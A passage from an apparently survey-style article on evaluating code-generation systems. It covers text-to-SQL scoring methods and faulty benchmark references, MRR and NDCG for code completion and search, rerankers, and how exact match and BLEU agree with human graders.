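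Matching favors fine-tuned systems because they have learned how Spider's annotators write queries. A question about the number of dogs can lead to `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, or to `COUNT(dog_id)`, which counts rows where the identifier is filled in. If every dog has an identifier, the results are the same. Ascoli and colleagues found that C3 and DIN-SQL, which are based solely on GPT, tended to name a column where the reference used `*`. DAIL-SQL and SuperSQL show the model similar questions from the training set, which gives it examples of the annotators' style. These two systems score 9.9 to 25.2 points higher than C3 and DIN-SQL on ESM, but only 1.2 to 6.3 points higher on execution.

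Ascoli and colleagues also counted errors on Spider's separate evaluation set. ESM produced false negatives on 3.8% to 4.3% of questions for the fine-tuned systems. For the prompted ones, the rate ranged from 3.2% for DAIL-SQL to 17.5% for C3. Tree matching accepted 58.5% of C3's queries, so the 17.5% that ESM wrongly rejected made up about 30% of C3's correct answers, compared with about 5% for CodeS. As a result, C3 trailed CodeS by 30 points on ESM but by only 15 on tree matching.

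The highest false negative rate on BIRD was 28.9%, for CodeS, a fine-tuned system, so unfamiliar style can't be the main explanation. The cause is largely the script's parser, which splits a query into clauses. It can't handle a list of values after IN, more than one subquery, or a query that selects from the result of another. BIRD's reference queries are often more complex than the parser was designed for, and the script marks any query it can't parse as wrong. Five systems with execution accuracies between 37.4% and 52.1% received ESM scores between 5.7% and 9.1%. By Ascoli and colleagues' count, ESM rejected nearly four in five of the correct queries that CodeS wrote.

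Execution also had high error rates on Spider, with false positives on 10.0% to 12.1% of questions for fine-tuned systems and 15.0% to 23.0% for prompted ones. These rates are well above the 6.5% that Zhong and colleagues found, probably in part because Ascoli and colleagues use a stricter standard. They require two queries to agree on every database that the schema, the formal description of the tables and their rules, allows. If no two dogs share a name but the schema doesn't forbid it, a query that lists the names and one that lists each name once count as different, even though their results are the same. Queries written by prompted models often rely on such unstated assumptions.

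How serious this is depends on the database. The query always returns the right answer if the owner never registers two dogs under one name, but it may fail later without warning if the data can change. The 23.0% figure therefore measures unsafe queries and overstates how many wrong answers a user of the existing databases would see.

### Repairing the match with syntax trees

Ascoli and colleagues designed Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM) to keep the speed of text comparison without its errors. It turns both queries into syntax trees, rewrites the trees in a standard form, and checks whether they are the same. Unlike Spider's script, it compares join conditions, LIMIT values and every use of DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicate rows.

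The rewriting uses nine simple rules for differences such as capitalization, table aliases, and column order, and another 26 for queries with different structures. Of those 26, 16 apply only under a stated condition. For example, `COUNT(dog_id)` is equivalent to `COUNT(*)` if the schema requires `dog_id` to be non-null, and `SELECT DISTINCT name` is equivalent to `SELECT name` if it requires names to be unique. The rule for the heaviest dog requires a non-empty table, because on an empty table `MAX` returns one row with a null value and the sorted query returns no rows.

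The rule that removes unnecessary joins is the most useful one for systems that draw on Spider's training set. The training queries include such joins inconsistently, so a system that copies their style can't predict whether the reference query will have one.

Ascoli and colleagues report that tree matching had false positives on at most 0.3% of questions and false negatives on at most 2.7%. These rates may be optimistic because the team wrote the matching rules after examining mismatches from the systems it tested, and a new model may write queries in ways that no rule covers. At least one rule is also unsafe. It always treats a LEFT JOIN and a NOT IN as equivalent ways to find rows without a match in another table. But if the other table's column contains a missing value, NOT IN returns nothing, while the LEFT JOIN still finds the rows.

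Compared with ESM, tree matching lowers the scores of all four fine-tuned systems by 3 to 6 points and raises those of the prompted systems. Ascoli and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned systems had never had to get certain details right, since even random join conditions would not have affected their ESM scores. SuperSQL and RESDSQL score almost the same under tree matching, at 75.1% and 74.9%. The new ranking of the eight systems has a rank correlation of 0.76 with each of the two earlier rankings.

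### Experts who judge against the question

ESM, execution and tree matching all compare a query with the reference. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, asked instead whether a query answers the question. They took 200 queries that two systems, SuperSQL and TA-ACL, had written for BIRD. Half returned the same result as the reference and half did not. Three of the authors, each with more than three years' experience of running databases, judged the queries independently and then settled their disagreements:

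| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as the reference | 79 | 21 |
| Different result | 17 | 83 |

These counts follow from the paper's accuracy table and fit its worked examples, but its text swaps the 21 and the 17 between the two groups.

The experts agreed with execution on 162 of the 200 queries, or 81%. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance (50% in this sample) and 100 is perfect agreement. Before their discussion, the experts' agreement with one another was 79 on a similar scale, so some of these queries are hard for people to judge too.

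One false positive involves a question about charter schools that the state funds directly. The system filtered on a general column for funding type instead of the column for charter funding, which BIRD's notes describe as different, but both queries happened to return 2. Kim and colleagues illustrate false negatives with the question "Who has the highest score?" The reference query sorts the students and keeps one, although two share the top score. A query that returns both is a better answer, but execution marks it wrong.

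Ascoli and colleagues' results show no false negatives for execution on any system, whereas the experts' judgments produced 17, because the standards of correctness differ. Ascoli and colleagues count a query as correct if it is equivalent to the reference, and equivalent queries return the same result on every database. This definition makes false negatives for execution impossible, so the rate of zero is not evidence of the references' quality. The experts could accept a query that disagreed with the reference if the reference was wrong or the question had several good answers.

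Expert review is slow, so Kim and colleagues built an automatic judge, FLEX. It gives GPT-4o the question, the schema, both queries and a list of criteria. It includes the queries' results only if they differ, because GPT-4o was more likely to overlook faulty logic when shown matching results. The judge's kappa with the experts was 87, but it fell to 29 without the reference query. Earlier judges based on language models had agreed with the experts slightly less often than execution-based scoring did.

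Kim and colleagues then used FLEX to rescore 50 sets of published results. Scores rose by an average of 2.6 points on each benchmark, and systems moved in the rankings by up to five places on BIRD and eight on Spider. Prompted systems gained most. SuperSQL rose from 57.4% to 64.1% on BIRD, while the fine-tuned CodeS-7B fell from 54.9% to 53.6%. Kim and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned systems have learned what the annotators' results look like, such as which columns to return and in what order. If so, execution also favors systems familiar with the benchmark, though less than ESM does.

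The size of these gains is doubtful, however, because the experts' verdicts suggest that scores should have fallen instead. SuperSQL and TA-ACL each matched the reference's result on about 57% of BIRD's questions. If 79% of those queries and 17% of the rest are correct, their true accuracy is about 52%, give or take 5 or 6 points. FLEX gave them 64% and 60%. The judge agreed with the experts on 99 of the 100 queries with different results but on only 88 of those with matching results, so it may be accepting faulty queries that happen to return the right result.

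### When the reference is wrong

A stricter comparison with the reference query helps only if the reference is correct. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a logic solver to search for small databases, with at most five rows per table, on which a generated query and the reference give different results. When it tested ten strong systems on BIRD this way, accuracy was 10 to 14 points lower than with ordinary execution, and the leading system dropped to fourth place.

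They examined 50 of the leading system's rejected queries and found that the query was at fault in only 26% of cases. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference was wrong in more than half. For example, one question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of an antibody. The annotator meant to exclude two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`, but wrote `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the standalone `'+-'` as false, so patients with that code are not excluded. On BIRD's data, this reference and a correct query return the same date of birth. Execution therefore accepts the correct query by luck, while the solver's more rigorous test rejects it.

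On 36 questions, all ten systems disagreed with the reference even though they had passed ordinary execution. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for such faults. An AI agent ran test queries against each database and reported suspected errors. The researchers checked every report, then searched for similar errors the agent had missed. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider.

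Some faults are plain mistakes. A reference for the slowest lap in a race sorts the times as text, which can put them in the wrong order, and a geographic query swaps latitude and longitude. Others involve subject knowledge, such as a note that equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The count also includes ambiguous questions, which appear in 78 of the 263 faulty examples in BIRD (an example can have several faults), so the share of wrong reference queries is lower than the headline rate. In a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, Jin and colleagues corrected 48 examples, and 41 of those corrections changed the query.

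They ran 16 systems on this sample before and after the corrections. Twelve scores rose and four fell, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS, a system based on prompting, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Systems moved five places on average, and two fell nine.

Many of CHESS's original failures were false negatives. Twelve of its answers became correct after changes to the reference query alone, and in five of these the annotator had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. The fine-tuned CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Two of its lost points came from questions where it had made the annotator's mistake about duplicates. Two questions are weak evidence, but they fit the concern that a system trained on annotators' queries learns their errors and gets credit for them under any metric based on the same references.

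The ranking of systems on the corrected sample had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the original one. With only 16 systems, this estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7), and on 100 questions a gap of a few points between two systems could be chance. Some of the change also came from clearer questions, since the researchers reworded 19 of them and the systems then wrote new queries. But the original sample ranked the systems much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85, so an unusual choice of questions is unlikely to explain the change.

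In a further test, Jin and colleagues separated the effect of faulty references from that of false positives in execution. In six of the corrected examples, they had added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by coincidence. Leaving those rows out barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.95). When human annotators corrected only the queries and left the questions and notes unchanged, the correlation with the fully corrected ranking was 0.59. The ranking of systems on BIRD seems to depend more on the quality of the questions and references than on a few extra rows that expose wrong queries.

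BIRD's maintainers have corrected the development set more than once. A cleaning in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, according to BIRD. In November 2025, the maintainers released a revision with clearer questions and corrected queries (BIRD, 2025). Jin and colleagues' error rates apply to an earlier version, and scores from before and after this revision are not directly comparable.

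## Ranking tests for code completion and code search

The wrong references in BIRD came from annotators who wrote queries for the benchmark. Code completion tests take their references from existing programs, so most references are correct, but another answer may be just as good.

### Hiding a call in existing code

*Collective Intelligence for Smarter API Recommendations in Python* (D'Souza, Yang and Lopes, 2016) describes the usual experiment for code completion. The researchers took calls to 20 popular libraries from GitHub projects and cut each program off at the dot before the method's name. Their system, PyReco, then suggested up to ten methods, and only the method the programmer had used counted as correct. The answer is already in the file, so nobody has to label anything, and the researchers could run about 30,000 queries.

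The assumption of a single correct answer is nearly true when the file already determines the name. If a class keeps its database connection in `self.conn` and the next line has to close it, no other attribute is correct. The assumption fails when several methods would work. In one of D'Souza and colleagues' examples, PyReco suggests `readline`, `read` and `close` for an open file. If the programmer used `read`, the reciprocal rank is 1/2, although many programs could use either of the first two. `logger.info` and `logger.debug` both write a message to a log, and the choice between them is often a matter of taste. This may partly explain why PyReco's MRR was 0.43 for Python's logging library and 0.73 for its regular expressions library. But PyReco also left the right method out of more of its lists for logging (27% against 3%).

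A low MRR can result mostly from missing answers rather than poor ordering. D'Souza and colleagues compared PyReco, which orders methods by relevance, with Jedi, which lists them alphabetically. On Python's standard libraries, PyReco's MRR was about 0.5 and Jedi's was 0.11, but Jedi's list lacked the right method in more than half of the queries. On most of the other libraries, Jedi almost never offered the right method and scored close to 0. D'Souza and colleagues therefore concede that the experiment can't show how much ordering by relevance helps.

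### TreeRanker

TreeRanker, the system that Cipollone and colleagues built, takes the list as given and only reorders it. It works in four steps:

1. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, finds the names that are valid after the dot.
2. TreeRanker splits each name into the language model's tokens and arranges the names in a tree, so that names with the same first tokens share a branch.
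3. The model reads the code before the dot and gives a probability for each token that could come next in the tree. TreeRanker records all of these probabilities, follows the likeliest branch and repeats the step until only one name remains.
4. The names with the most scored tokens come first, and the last recorded probability breaks ties.

In the paper's example, a method writes a graph to a file, and the next line begins `f.write(self.`. The model picks `node` and then `_`, which leaves only `node_style`. `nodes` ranks second because it shares a branch with `node_style`, even though the model gave it a final probability of almost zero. `edge_style` ranks third with a probability of 2.6%. If the file format allows the styles in any order, `edge_style` would be as good a completion as `node_style`, but a test with one reference can count only one of them as correct.

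Cipollone and colleagues used two sets of tasks. DotPrompts has 7,332 places in Java code, and StartingPoints has 1,487 places in Python code where the missing name comes from the project itself. They removed Python tasks where the list of names from the code editor IntelliJ lacked the right one or had fewer than five valid ones. The Python scores therefore measure only how well the names are ordered, whereas in actual use the right name would sometimes be missing from the list.

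They compared TreeRanker with the menus of two editors, IntelliJ and Visual Studio Code. They also tried beam search, in which the model writes out several likely continuations (20 in the table), and an exhaustive method that computes the full probability of every name on the list. The table shows MRR and the share of tasks in which the right name ranked first. The language model is very small (135 million parameters) except in the last row.

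| Method | Python MRR | Python top 1 | Java MRR | Java top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | – | – | 0.45 | 32% |
| IntelliJ | 0.49 | 33% | 0.60 | 46% |
| Beam search, valid names only | 0.65 | 59% | 0.73 | 68% |
| Every name scored in full | 0.72 | 60% | 0.76 | 66% |
| TreeRanker | 0.73 | 62% | 0.76 | 67% |
| TreeRanker, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.84 | 78% | 0.88 | 83% |

TreeRanker outperformed both editors and matched the exhaustive method, which scores every name, while running much faster. On Java, its ranking step took 55 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the exhaustive method.

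TreeRanker's lead over beam search on Java depends on the metric. Beam search put the right name first slightly more often, though the two methods tied on this measure with the three larger models. TreeRanker's MRR was higher because of results below first place, since beam search's 20 continuations lacked the right name on 19% of the tasks. In an editor that shows one suggestion, the two would be about equally accurate on Java, and TreeRanker's advantage would be speed.

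The same system also scores higher when more of the hidden names appear earlier in the file. With the largest model, TreeRanker's MRR on Python was 0.84 overall but 0.59 on the 340 tasks whose answer had not yet appeared, which implies about 0.91 on the other 1,147. On Java, it was 0.77 for new names and about 0.94 for repeated ones. Scores on new names are also harder to interpret because the earlier code is less likely to rule out alternatives. Cipollone and colleagues left tests with working developers to future work.

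### A regression test for the type checker ty

Developers can also use MRR to detect when a change has made their own tool worse. In October 2025 the developers of ty, a type checker for Python that also suggests completions, added a test for this to the repository that ty shares with Ruff, another Python tool. Ruff's *ty_completion_eval* (2025) contains small Python projects with marked cursor positions and one expected answer for each position. After `foo.frob`, for example, the expected answer is `frobnicate`, the only method that the example class defines. If the name needs an import, the answer includes the module, so the expected answer for `RegexFl` is `re.RegexFlag`.

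Assuming one correct answer is safer here than in mined code, because the developers can choose cases where they know what the tool should suggest.

The test runs automatically when someone proposes a change, and it fails if MRR drops below a threshold. In the documentation's sample run, MRR is 0.204 and the threshold is only 0.001, so the test would catch little except a near-complete breakdown. A second, much stricter check fails if the rank of the expected answer for any task differs from the rank stored in the repository, even if it has improved. The developer then has to inspect the differences and save the new ranks. This check catches changes that an average would miss, such as one answer falling from first place to second while another rises from second to first.

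### What an average over all tokens hides

The ty test and TreeRanker evaluate completion only on names that a programmer might want help with. Many older tests include every token in a file, even those that are easy to predict. Suppose 60% of the tokens are brackets, commas and keywords, and a system gets 95% of them right. If its accuracy on the remaining tokens rises from 30% to 45%, its overall accuracy rises only from 69% to 75%. Including easy tokens also makes improvements on the harder ones look smaller when the metric is MRR.

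*A Methodology for Refined Evaluation of ML-based Code Completion Approaches* (Le, Rashidi and Andrzejak, 2021) proposed the Code Token Type Taxonomy, which sorts tokens by their role in the syntax (such as variable, method call or keyword), the surrounding code, where the name was defined, their length and their frequency. Researchers can then compute accuracy or MRR separately for each type and see how the scores differ.

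Le and colleagues tried it on two versions of a completion model for Python. The first could produce only words from a fixed vocabulary, while the second could assemble new words from pieces. Overall accuracy was 66.9% for the first and 71.2% for the second, a relative gain of 6.5%. But the gain was 34% on variables and 42% on literals (values written directly in the code, such as numbers), which Le and colleagues consider the two most relevant kinds of completion. On tokens of more than ten characters, accuracy at least doubled, to about 32%. The second version did worse on only one type of token, module names.

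More than half of the test items were mostly internal nodes of the syntax tree, which programmers never type, and the second version predicted these items only slightly better than the first. Both versions already did well on keywords. If models were tested on predicting the text of a file instead of its syntax tree, punctuation would probably dilute the average improvement in the same way.

### Code search among 999 distractors

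Code search tests have a similar design, but the hidden item is a whole function. For *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected about 2 million functions with documentation from GitHub. The query is the first paragraph of a function's documentation, and the system has to find that function among 999 distractors, which are functions paired with other documentation. In *Multimodal Representation for Neural Code Search*, Gu, Chen and Monperrus (2021) took the 999 distractors from the same batch of test data and averaged MRR over the batches. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) still uses batches of 1,000.

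The number of distractors has a large effect on MRR. Suppose each distractor has a chance q of ranking above the reference, independently of the others. With N distractors, the expected reciprocal rank is

(1 − (1 − q)^(N+1)) / ((N + 1) × q)

For q = 0.001, this is 0.95 with 99 distractors, 0.63 with 999 and 0.10 with 9,999, although the system is equally good in all three cases. Real queries vary in difficulty, so actual scores should fall more slowly as distractors are added.

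*Launder-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can trace a rewritten project back to its source. One model's top-1 accuracy fell from 84% with two randomly drawn candidates to 42% with 20 and 7% with 1,382. Accuracy also depends on the choice of distractors. On the benchmark's own sets of 20, which include projects from the same field, the model's top-1 accuracy was only 22%. Random functions from other pairs are probably easy distractors too, since most of them are unrelated to the query.

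Pool size can also distort comparisons within one paper. Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026), in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, built a test for a Russian business software platform. Their model had an MRR@10 of 0.42 on questions from a forum and 0.68 on titles from a catalogue of snippets. They attribute the gap to longer questions and unlabelled correct answers. But the model searched 2,883 snippets for each forum question and only 530 for each catalogue title, so some of the gap probably comes from pool size.

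### Correct snippets without a label

Any of the 999 distractors may also answer the query. Suppose a perfect system ranks all the correct functions at the top in random order, but only one of them is labelled as correct. With one unlabelled correct function, MRR averages (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75. With four, it averages 0.46. A larger pool will usually contain more unlabelled correct functions, so MRR falls both because the search is harder and because more of these functions can rank above the labelled one.

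*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026), a benchmark, measured how common such functions are. It pairs each of 20,604 real search queries about Python with 20 candidate functions. AI agents labelled all 412,080 pairs, writing and running tests when it was unclear whether a function met the request. Experts also used tests to label a sample of 1,000 pairs. The agents agreed with the experts on 93.9% of these, while programmers who only read the code agreed on 89.1%. Of the functions that satisfied at least one query, 36.7% satisfied two or more. A test that assigns each function to one query would mark these functions wrong for the other queries they satisfy.

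Gong and colleagues labelled 20 candidates per query, which they chose by averaging the similarity scores of three search models. When they let each model choose its own 20, only 9% to 16% of its choices were in the combined selection. They take this as a sign that the selection doesn't favour any one model. But it also suggests that, even with 20 labels per query, most of the functions a single model ranks highly have no label and so count as wrong. The best system they tested had an MRR of only 0.175 on the full benchmark, which may be partly due to missing labels.

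*Beyond Retrieval* reduces the problem by taking its labels from test runs. Its pool contains 3,414 programs that two language models wrote for 342 contest problems. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for the problem in the query. Of the queries that describe a problem in words, 68% have at least two correct programs. Programs that fail the tests stay in the pool as distractors, so a system gets no credit for returning a wrong program for the right problem. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) makes the task harder by adding near-copies of correct functions, each with one edit that breaks it.

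Another remedy is to judge the results that the systems return. *MediaWiki Code2Code Search* (2026) merges the top ten results of two systems, removes duplicates and has blinded judges grade each one. Neither system can then lose credit for an unlabelled result in its top ten, though a third system tested later could.

### What graded relevance adds

Search results can also be partly useful, which a label of correct or wrong can't express. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses grades instead. *ArkTS-CodeSearch* defines it as

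DCG@k = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

Suppose three functions have grades of 3 (exactly right), 2 (a good starting point) and 0 (irrelevant). If a system returns them in the order 2, 3, 0, its NDCG is 0.83. If it returns them in the order 0, 3, 2, its NDCG is 0.67. If only the function graded 3 counts as correct, the reciprocal rank is 1/2 for both lists, although only the first list starts with a useful function.

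NDCG adds little to MRR when each query has one reference and there are no relevance grades. It becomes 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 0.63 for second place, compared with 0.5 for reciprocal rank. Chesnokov and Mingazov's model scored 0.46 and 0.74 on NDCG@10, close to its MRR@10 scores of 0.42 and 0.68.

Husain and colleagues used both MRR and NDCG, and a different system scored best on each. On the test with 999 distractors, a model that uses word order had the highest MRR, 0.70, against 0.62 for the simplest model, which ignores word order. For NDCG, they took 99 real queries from Bing and asked programmers to grade likely results from 0 to 3. The simplest model did best on this test. Husain and colleagues suggest that matching keywords matters in real searches, and that documentation is a poor substitute for queries because the same person often writes it alongside the code, in the same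 vocabulary. The two tests also used different queries, so the reversal is not due to grading alone.

The programmers' grades agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), partly because some programmers marked down code that worked but was badly written. Ungraded functions also remain a problem, so Husain and colleagues computed NDCG both over the whole collection and over the graded functions only.

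### Choosing among generated programs

A language model can write many programs for one task, and a reranker then chooses among them. Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *DOCE*, compared ways of choosing from 50 programs that a model with 7 billion parameters had written. They measured how often the chosen program passed the benchmark's tests, here on a version of HumanEval with many more tests and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems:

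| How the reranker chooses | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| Highest probability under the model, adjusted for length | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| Most common output | 49.5% | 23.7% |
| Passes the example tests in the task | 59.7% | 29.6% |
| Passes the example tests, then most common output | 70.1% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 76.2% | 44.1% |

Li and colleagues found the most common output by running all the programs on the benchmark's test inputs, without using the expected results. They then chose the program whose outputs matched those of the most other programs. Combined with the example tests, this method closed 87% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible choice on HumanEval+. A user may not have such good inputs.

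Researchers usually judge rerankers by the program they rank first, because most systems submit one program and discard the rest. The score is also easy to interpret, since it lies between pass@1, the expected score of a random choice, and the share of tasks on which at least one program passes.

MRR would be more informative if someone tries the programs in order until one works, such as a developer looking through several suggestions or an agent running a slow test suite on one candidate at a time. Suppose rerankers A and B each rank a working program first on 60% of tasks. On the rest, A's first working program is in second place and B's is in tenth. Their first-choice scores are equal, but A's MRR is 0.80 and B's is 0.64. A needs an average of 1.4 test runs per task and B needs 4.6. If each run takes a lot of time or compute, the number of runs is a more direct measure than MRR, whose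 weights may not match the time or compute used.

An MRR over test results could also reveal a weakness in choosing by the most common output. Programs that give the same outputs on all the test inputs pass or fail together. If 20 of the 50 programs share the same wrong outputs and the next largest group, of 15, is correct, ranking them by agreement puts the first correct program 21st. Listing only one program from each group would move it up to second. The usual score would not change, because the first choice is wrong either way.

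## How the metrics agree with human graders

References and tests both substitute for a programmer reading the code and deciding whether it does the job. Some researchers have had people make that decision and compared the results with the automatic metrics. The most favorable result for exact match (EM) comes from *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022), which compared 23 metrics on two programming languages. EM agreed with the human graders more closely than any other metric did on one of the two languages.

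### Exact match on short snippets

Liguori and colleagues trained two models to turn English descriptions into short pieces of code from security testing. Some were in Python and others in assembly, a low-level language in which each instruction does one small thing, such as adding two numbers. The researchers read every answer to the test tasks (about 370 in assembly and 1,550 in Python) and decided whether it did what the description asked, regardless of whether it matched the reference. Several of them judged the answers independently and then settled their disagreements.

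The table shows how closely four of the metrics correlated with the human graders' verdicts on individual answers. Seq2Seq is an older kind of neural network, and CodeBERT was pretrained on millions of lines of code.

| Metric | Assembly, Seq2Seq | Assembly, CodeBERT | Python, Seq2Seq | Python, CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Edit similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
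| Whether the code compiles | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

BLEU-4 did badly partly because it looks for shared runs of four tokens, and the average assembly snippet has fewer than five tokens.

EM agreed with the graders much better on assembly than on Python because more of the correct assembly answers were identical to the reference. The graders accepted 53% of the assembly answers and 59% of the Python answers. Of the accepted answers, 79% were identical to the reference in assembly, but only 43% in Python. No answer they rejected matched the reference in either language, as one would expect if the references were correct.

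A metric without false positives has a simple correlation with a yes-or-no verdict. If a is the accuracy and m is the match rate, EM is a × m. The covariance of EM and the verdict is am(1 − a), and their variances are am(1 − am) and a(1 − a). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

correlation² = m × (1 − a) / (1 − am)

The fraction on the right is the share of non-matching answers that really are wrong. EM therefore correlates well with the graders' scores if most correct answers match and most non-matching answers are wrong.

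Out of 100 assembly answers, 53 were correct and about 42 matched the reference. Of the 58 that did not match, 47 (81%) were wrong. The squared correlation between exact match and human grades is the share of correct answers that matched times the share of non-matches that were wrong. For assembly this is 0.79 × 0.81, or 0.64, so the correlation is 0.80. For Python, about 25 answers matched and 75 did not, and 41 of those 75 (55%) were wrong. The squared correlation is therefore 0.43 × 0.55, or 0.24, and the correlation is 0.49. Both correlations fall between the values measured for the two models. If correct Python answers had matched as often as correct assembly answers, Python's correlation would have been 0.78, so nearly all of the difference between the languages comes from how many ways there are to write a correct answer.

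The formula also predicts what happens when a model improves and its match rate stays the same:

| Accuracy | Correlation if 79% of correct answers match | Correlation if 43% match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The high correlations for assembly came from models that got about half the tasks right, and they would not carry over to a model that gets nearly all of them right. If a model gets 90% of tasks right and 79% of its correct answers match the reference, about 29 answers in 100 don't match, and only 10 of those are wrong.

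Liguori and colleagues recommend EM for tasks on which models mostly fail, which fits this pattern. For very accurate models, they recommend checking whether the code compiles. That advice is weaker because, when nearly every answer is correct, a metric that accepts nearly everything will have an average close to the truth but won't identify the errors. In their data, 72% of the wrong assembly answers and 79% of the wrong Python answers compiled.

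A metric's average can also match the graders' by coincidence. On assembly code, one version of ROUGE, another score for overlapping wording, averaged 0.53, the same as the share of answers the graders accepted. But its scores were too low for correct answers (0.74 on average) and too high for wrong ones (0.28), and the two errors cancelled out.

Edit similarity agreed most closely with human graders on Python because it gives correct answers credit for being close to the reference. Correct answers averaged 0.91 and wrong ones 0.66. But an answer with a one-character error can still score high. In the paper's example, an answer scored 0.94 even though the error reversed a test of whether a number is odd.

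This is good evidence for EM on very short code, but the conditions were favourable. The models were small and are now old, and the snippets averaged about 5 tokens in assembly and 12 in Python. The graders were the paper's authors, and they don't report how often they disagreed before discussing their grades.

### Would a renamed loop variable work?

At least one Python answer that the graders accepted might fail in the file it was meant for. The reference was `for byte in encoder:`, and the model wrote `for bytes in encoder:`. If the description doesn't name the variable, both lines match it. But if the next line of the file uses `byte`, the program will stop with a `NameError`, unless an earlier line has already set `byte`. In that case, the program will use the old value on every pass through the loop, which is harder to notice.

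In that file, EM would correctly count the line as wrong, and the graders would be mistaken to accept it. They judged each snippet against its description, but someone using code completion needs a line that fits the surrounding code. To find out whether it fits, we would have to test the whole file or have a grader read it.

Such cases could make EM look worse than it is. If a tenth of the accepted Python answers had a fault of this kind, the true accuracy would be 53% instead of 59%, and the match rate would rise from 43% to 48%. The expected correlation would rise modestly, from 0.49 to 0.55, and EM would still be well below its result on assembly.

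### Ratings of whole systems

An older comparison looked at average scores for whole systems instead of single answers. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, asked ten people who knew Java and C# to rate code from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on three tasks. The table shows how well each metric's average correlated with the average rating:

| Task | Systems | EM | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
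| Writing Java methods from descriptions | 4 | 0.912 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Translating Java into C# | 4 | 0.968 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Fixing small bugs in Java | 3 | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.979 |

Each task has three or four systems, so high correlations are easy to get and small differences between correlations mean little. On the first task, EM more than tripled between the two weakest systems, from 3.1% to 10.5%, but their average ratings were nearly the same (1.89 and 1.99).

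The result for bug fixes fits the evidence from assembly. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one fix and that the judges scored the answers against that fix. The judges were therefore making much the same comparison as EM.

One of the four translation systems was a group of human experts. Their C# earned the highest rating, 4.25, but exactly matched the reference on only 63.5% of the tasks. The best model was close behind, with a rating of 4.04 and an EM of 60.2%. The practical ceiling for EM on this task is therefore roughly 64%, because even experts don't always write the same code as the reference.

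### How large a difference in scores has to be

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues asked a more practical question. If one model scores a few points higher than another, would developers also prefer its code? They collected grades on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Solves the problem |
| 3 | Helpful, but needs a slight change |
| 2 | Useful, but needs significant changes |
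| 1 | Contains something relevant, but writing from scratch would be easier |
| 0 | Irrelevant |

Sixteen developers graded five models on CoNaLa, a set of 472 Stack Overflow questions that mostly have one-line Python answers. Four developers graded two models on the 66 Hearthstone cards that Ling and colleagues used. Codex was graded only on CoNaLa, because it reproduced the reference code for the cards and had evidently seen it in training.

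On CoNaLa, Codex had an average grade of 59.9 out of 100 after rescaling, far above the 40.1 of the next best model. Their BLEU scores were almost the same, 33.0 and 33.1.

Five models make only ten pairs, which is too few to find a threshold. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore built dozens of artificial models from the real ones by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with either better-graded or worse-graded ones. They then compared every pair and used random resampling to check whether the metric and the grades each showed a reliable difference.

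"Out of the BLEU: How Should We Assess Quality of the Code Generation Models?" concludes that a lead of less than five points on CoNaLa, or two points on Hearthstone, is too small to say with 95% certainty that human graders would also prefer the higher-scoring model. Larger leads are reliable only with the better metrics. For leads of five to ten points on CoNaLa, BLEU disagreed with the graders on 12.0% of pairs, while ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, disagreed on 2.8%. On Hearthstone, BLEU disagreed on 27% of pairs even when the lead was four points or more.

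The artificial models are also closely related to one another. All the Hearthstone ones come from two models whose average grades were too close to distinguish (65.5 and 68.2), so the exact thresholds may not hold for other systems.

This research has no threshold for EM. Evtikhiev and colleagues left EM out because researchers rarely use so strict a metric as their main one. They also consider it less robust, which is fair for small test sets. If a system matches 20% of the references, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points on 66 cards, 4 points on 472 questions and 2 points on RepoCoder's 1,600 lines. These margins only account for chance in which tasks the test includes. A difference in style between two systems would add to the error.

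One argument against averaging BLEU scores supports using EM. Suppose every answer from model A has a BLEU score of 50, while half of model B's answers score 100 and the other half score 0. The averages are equal, but B writes perfect code half the time and A may never write anything that works. EM would be 50% for B and 0% for A.

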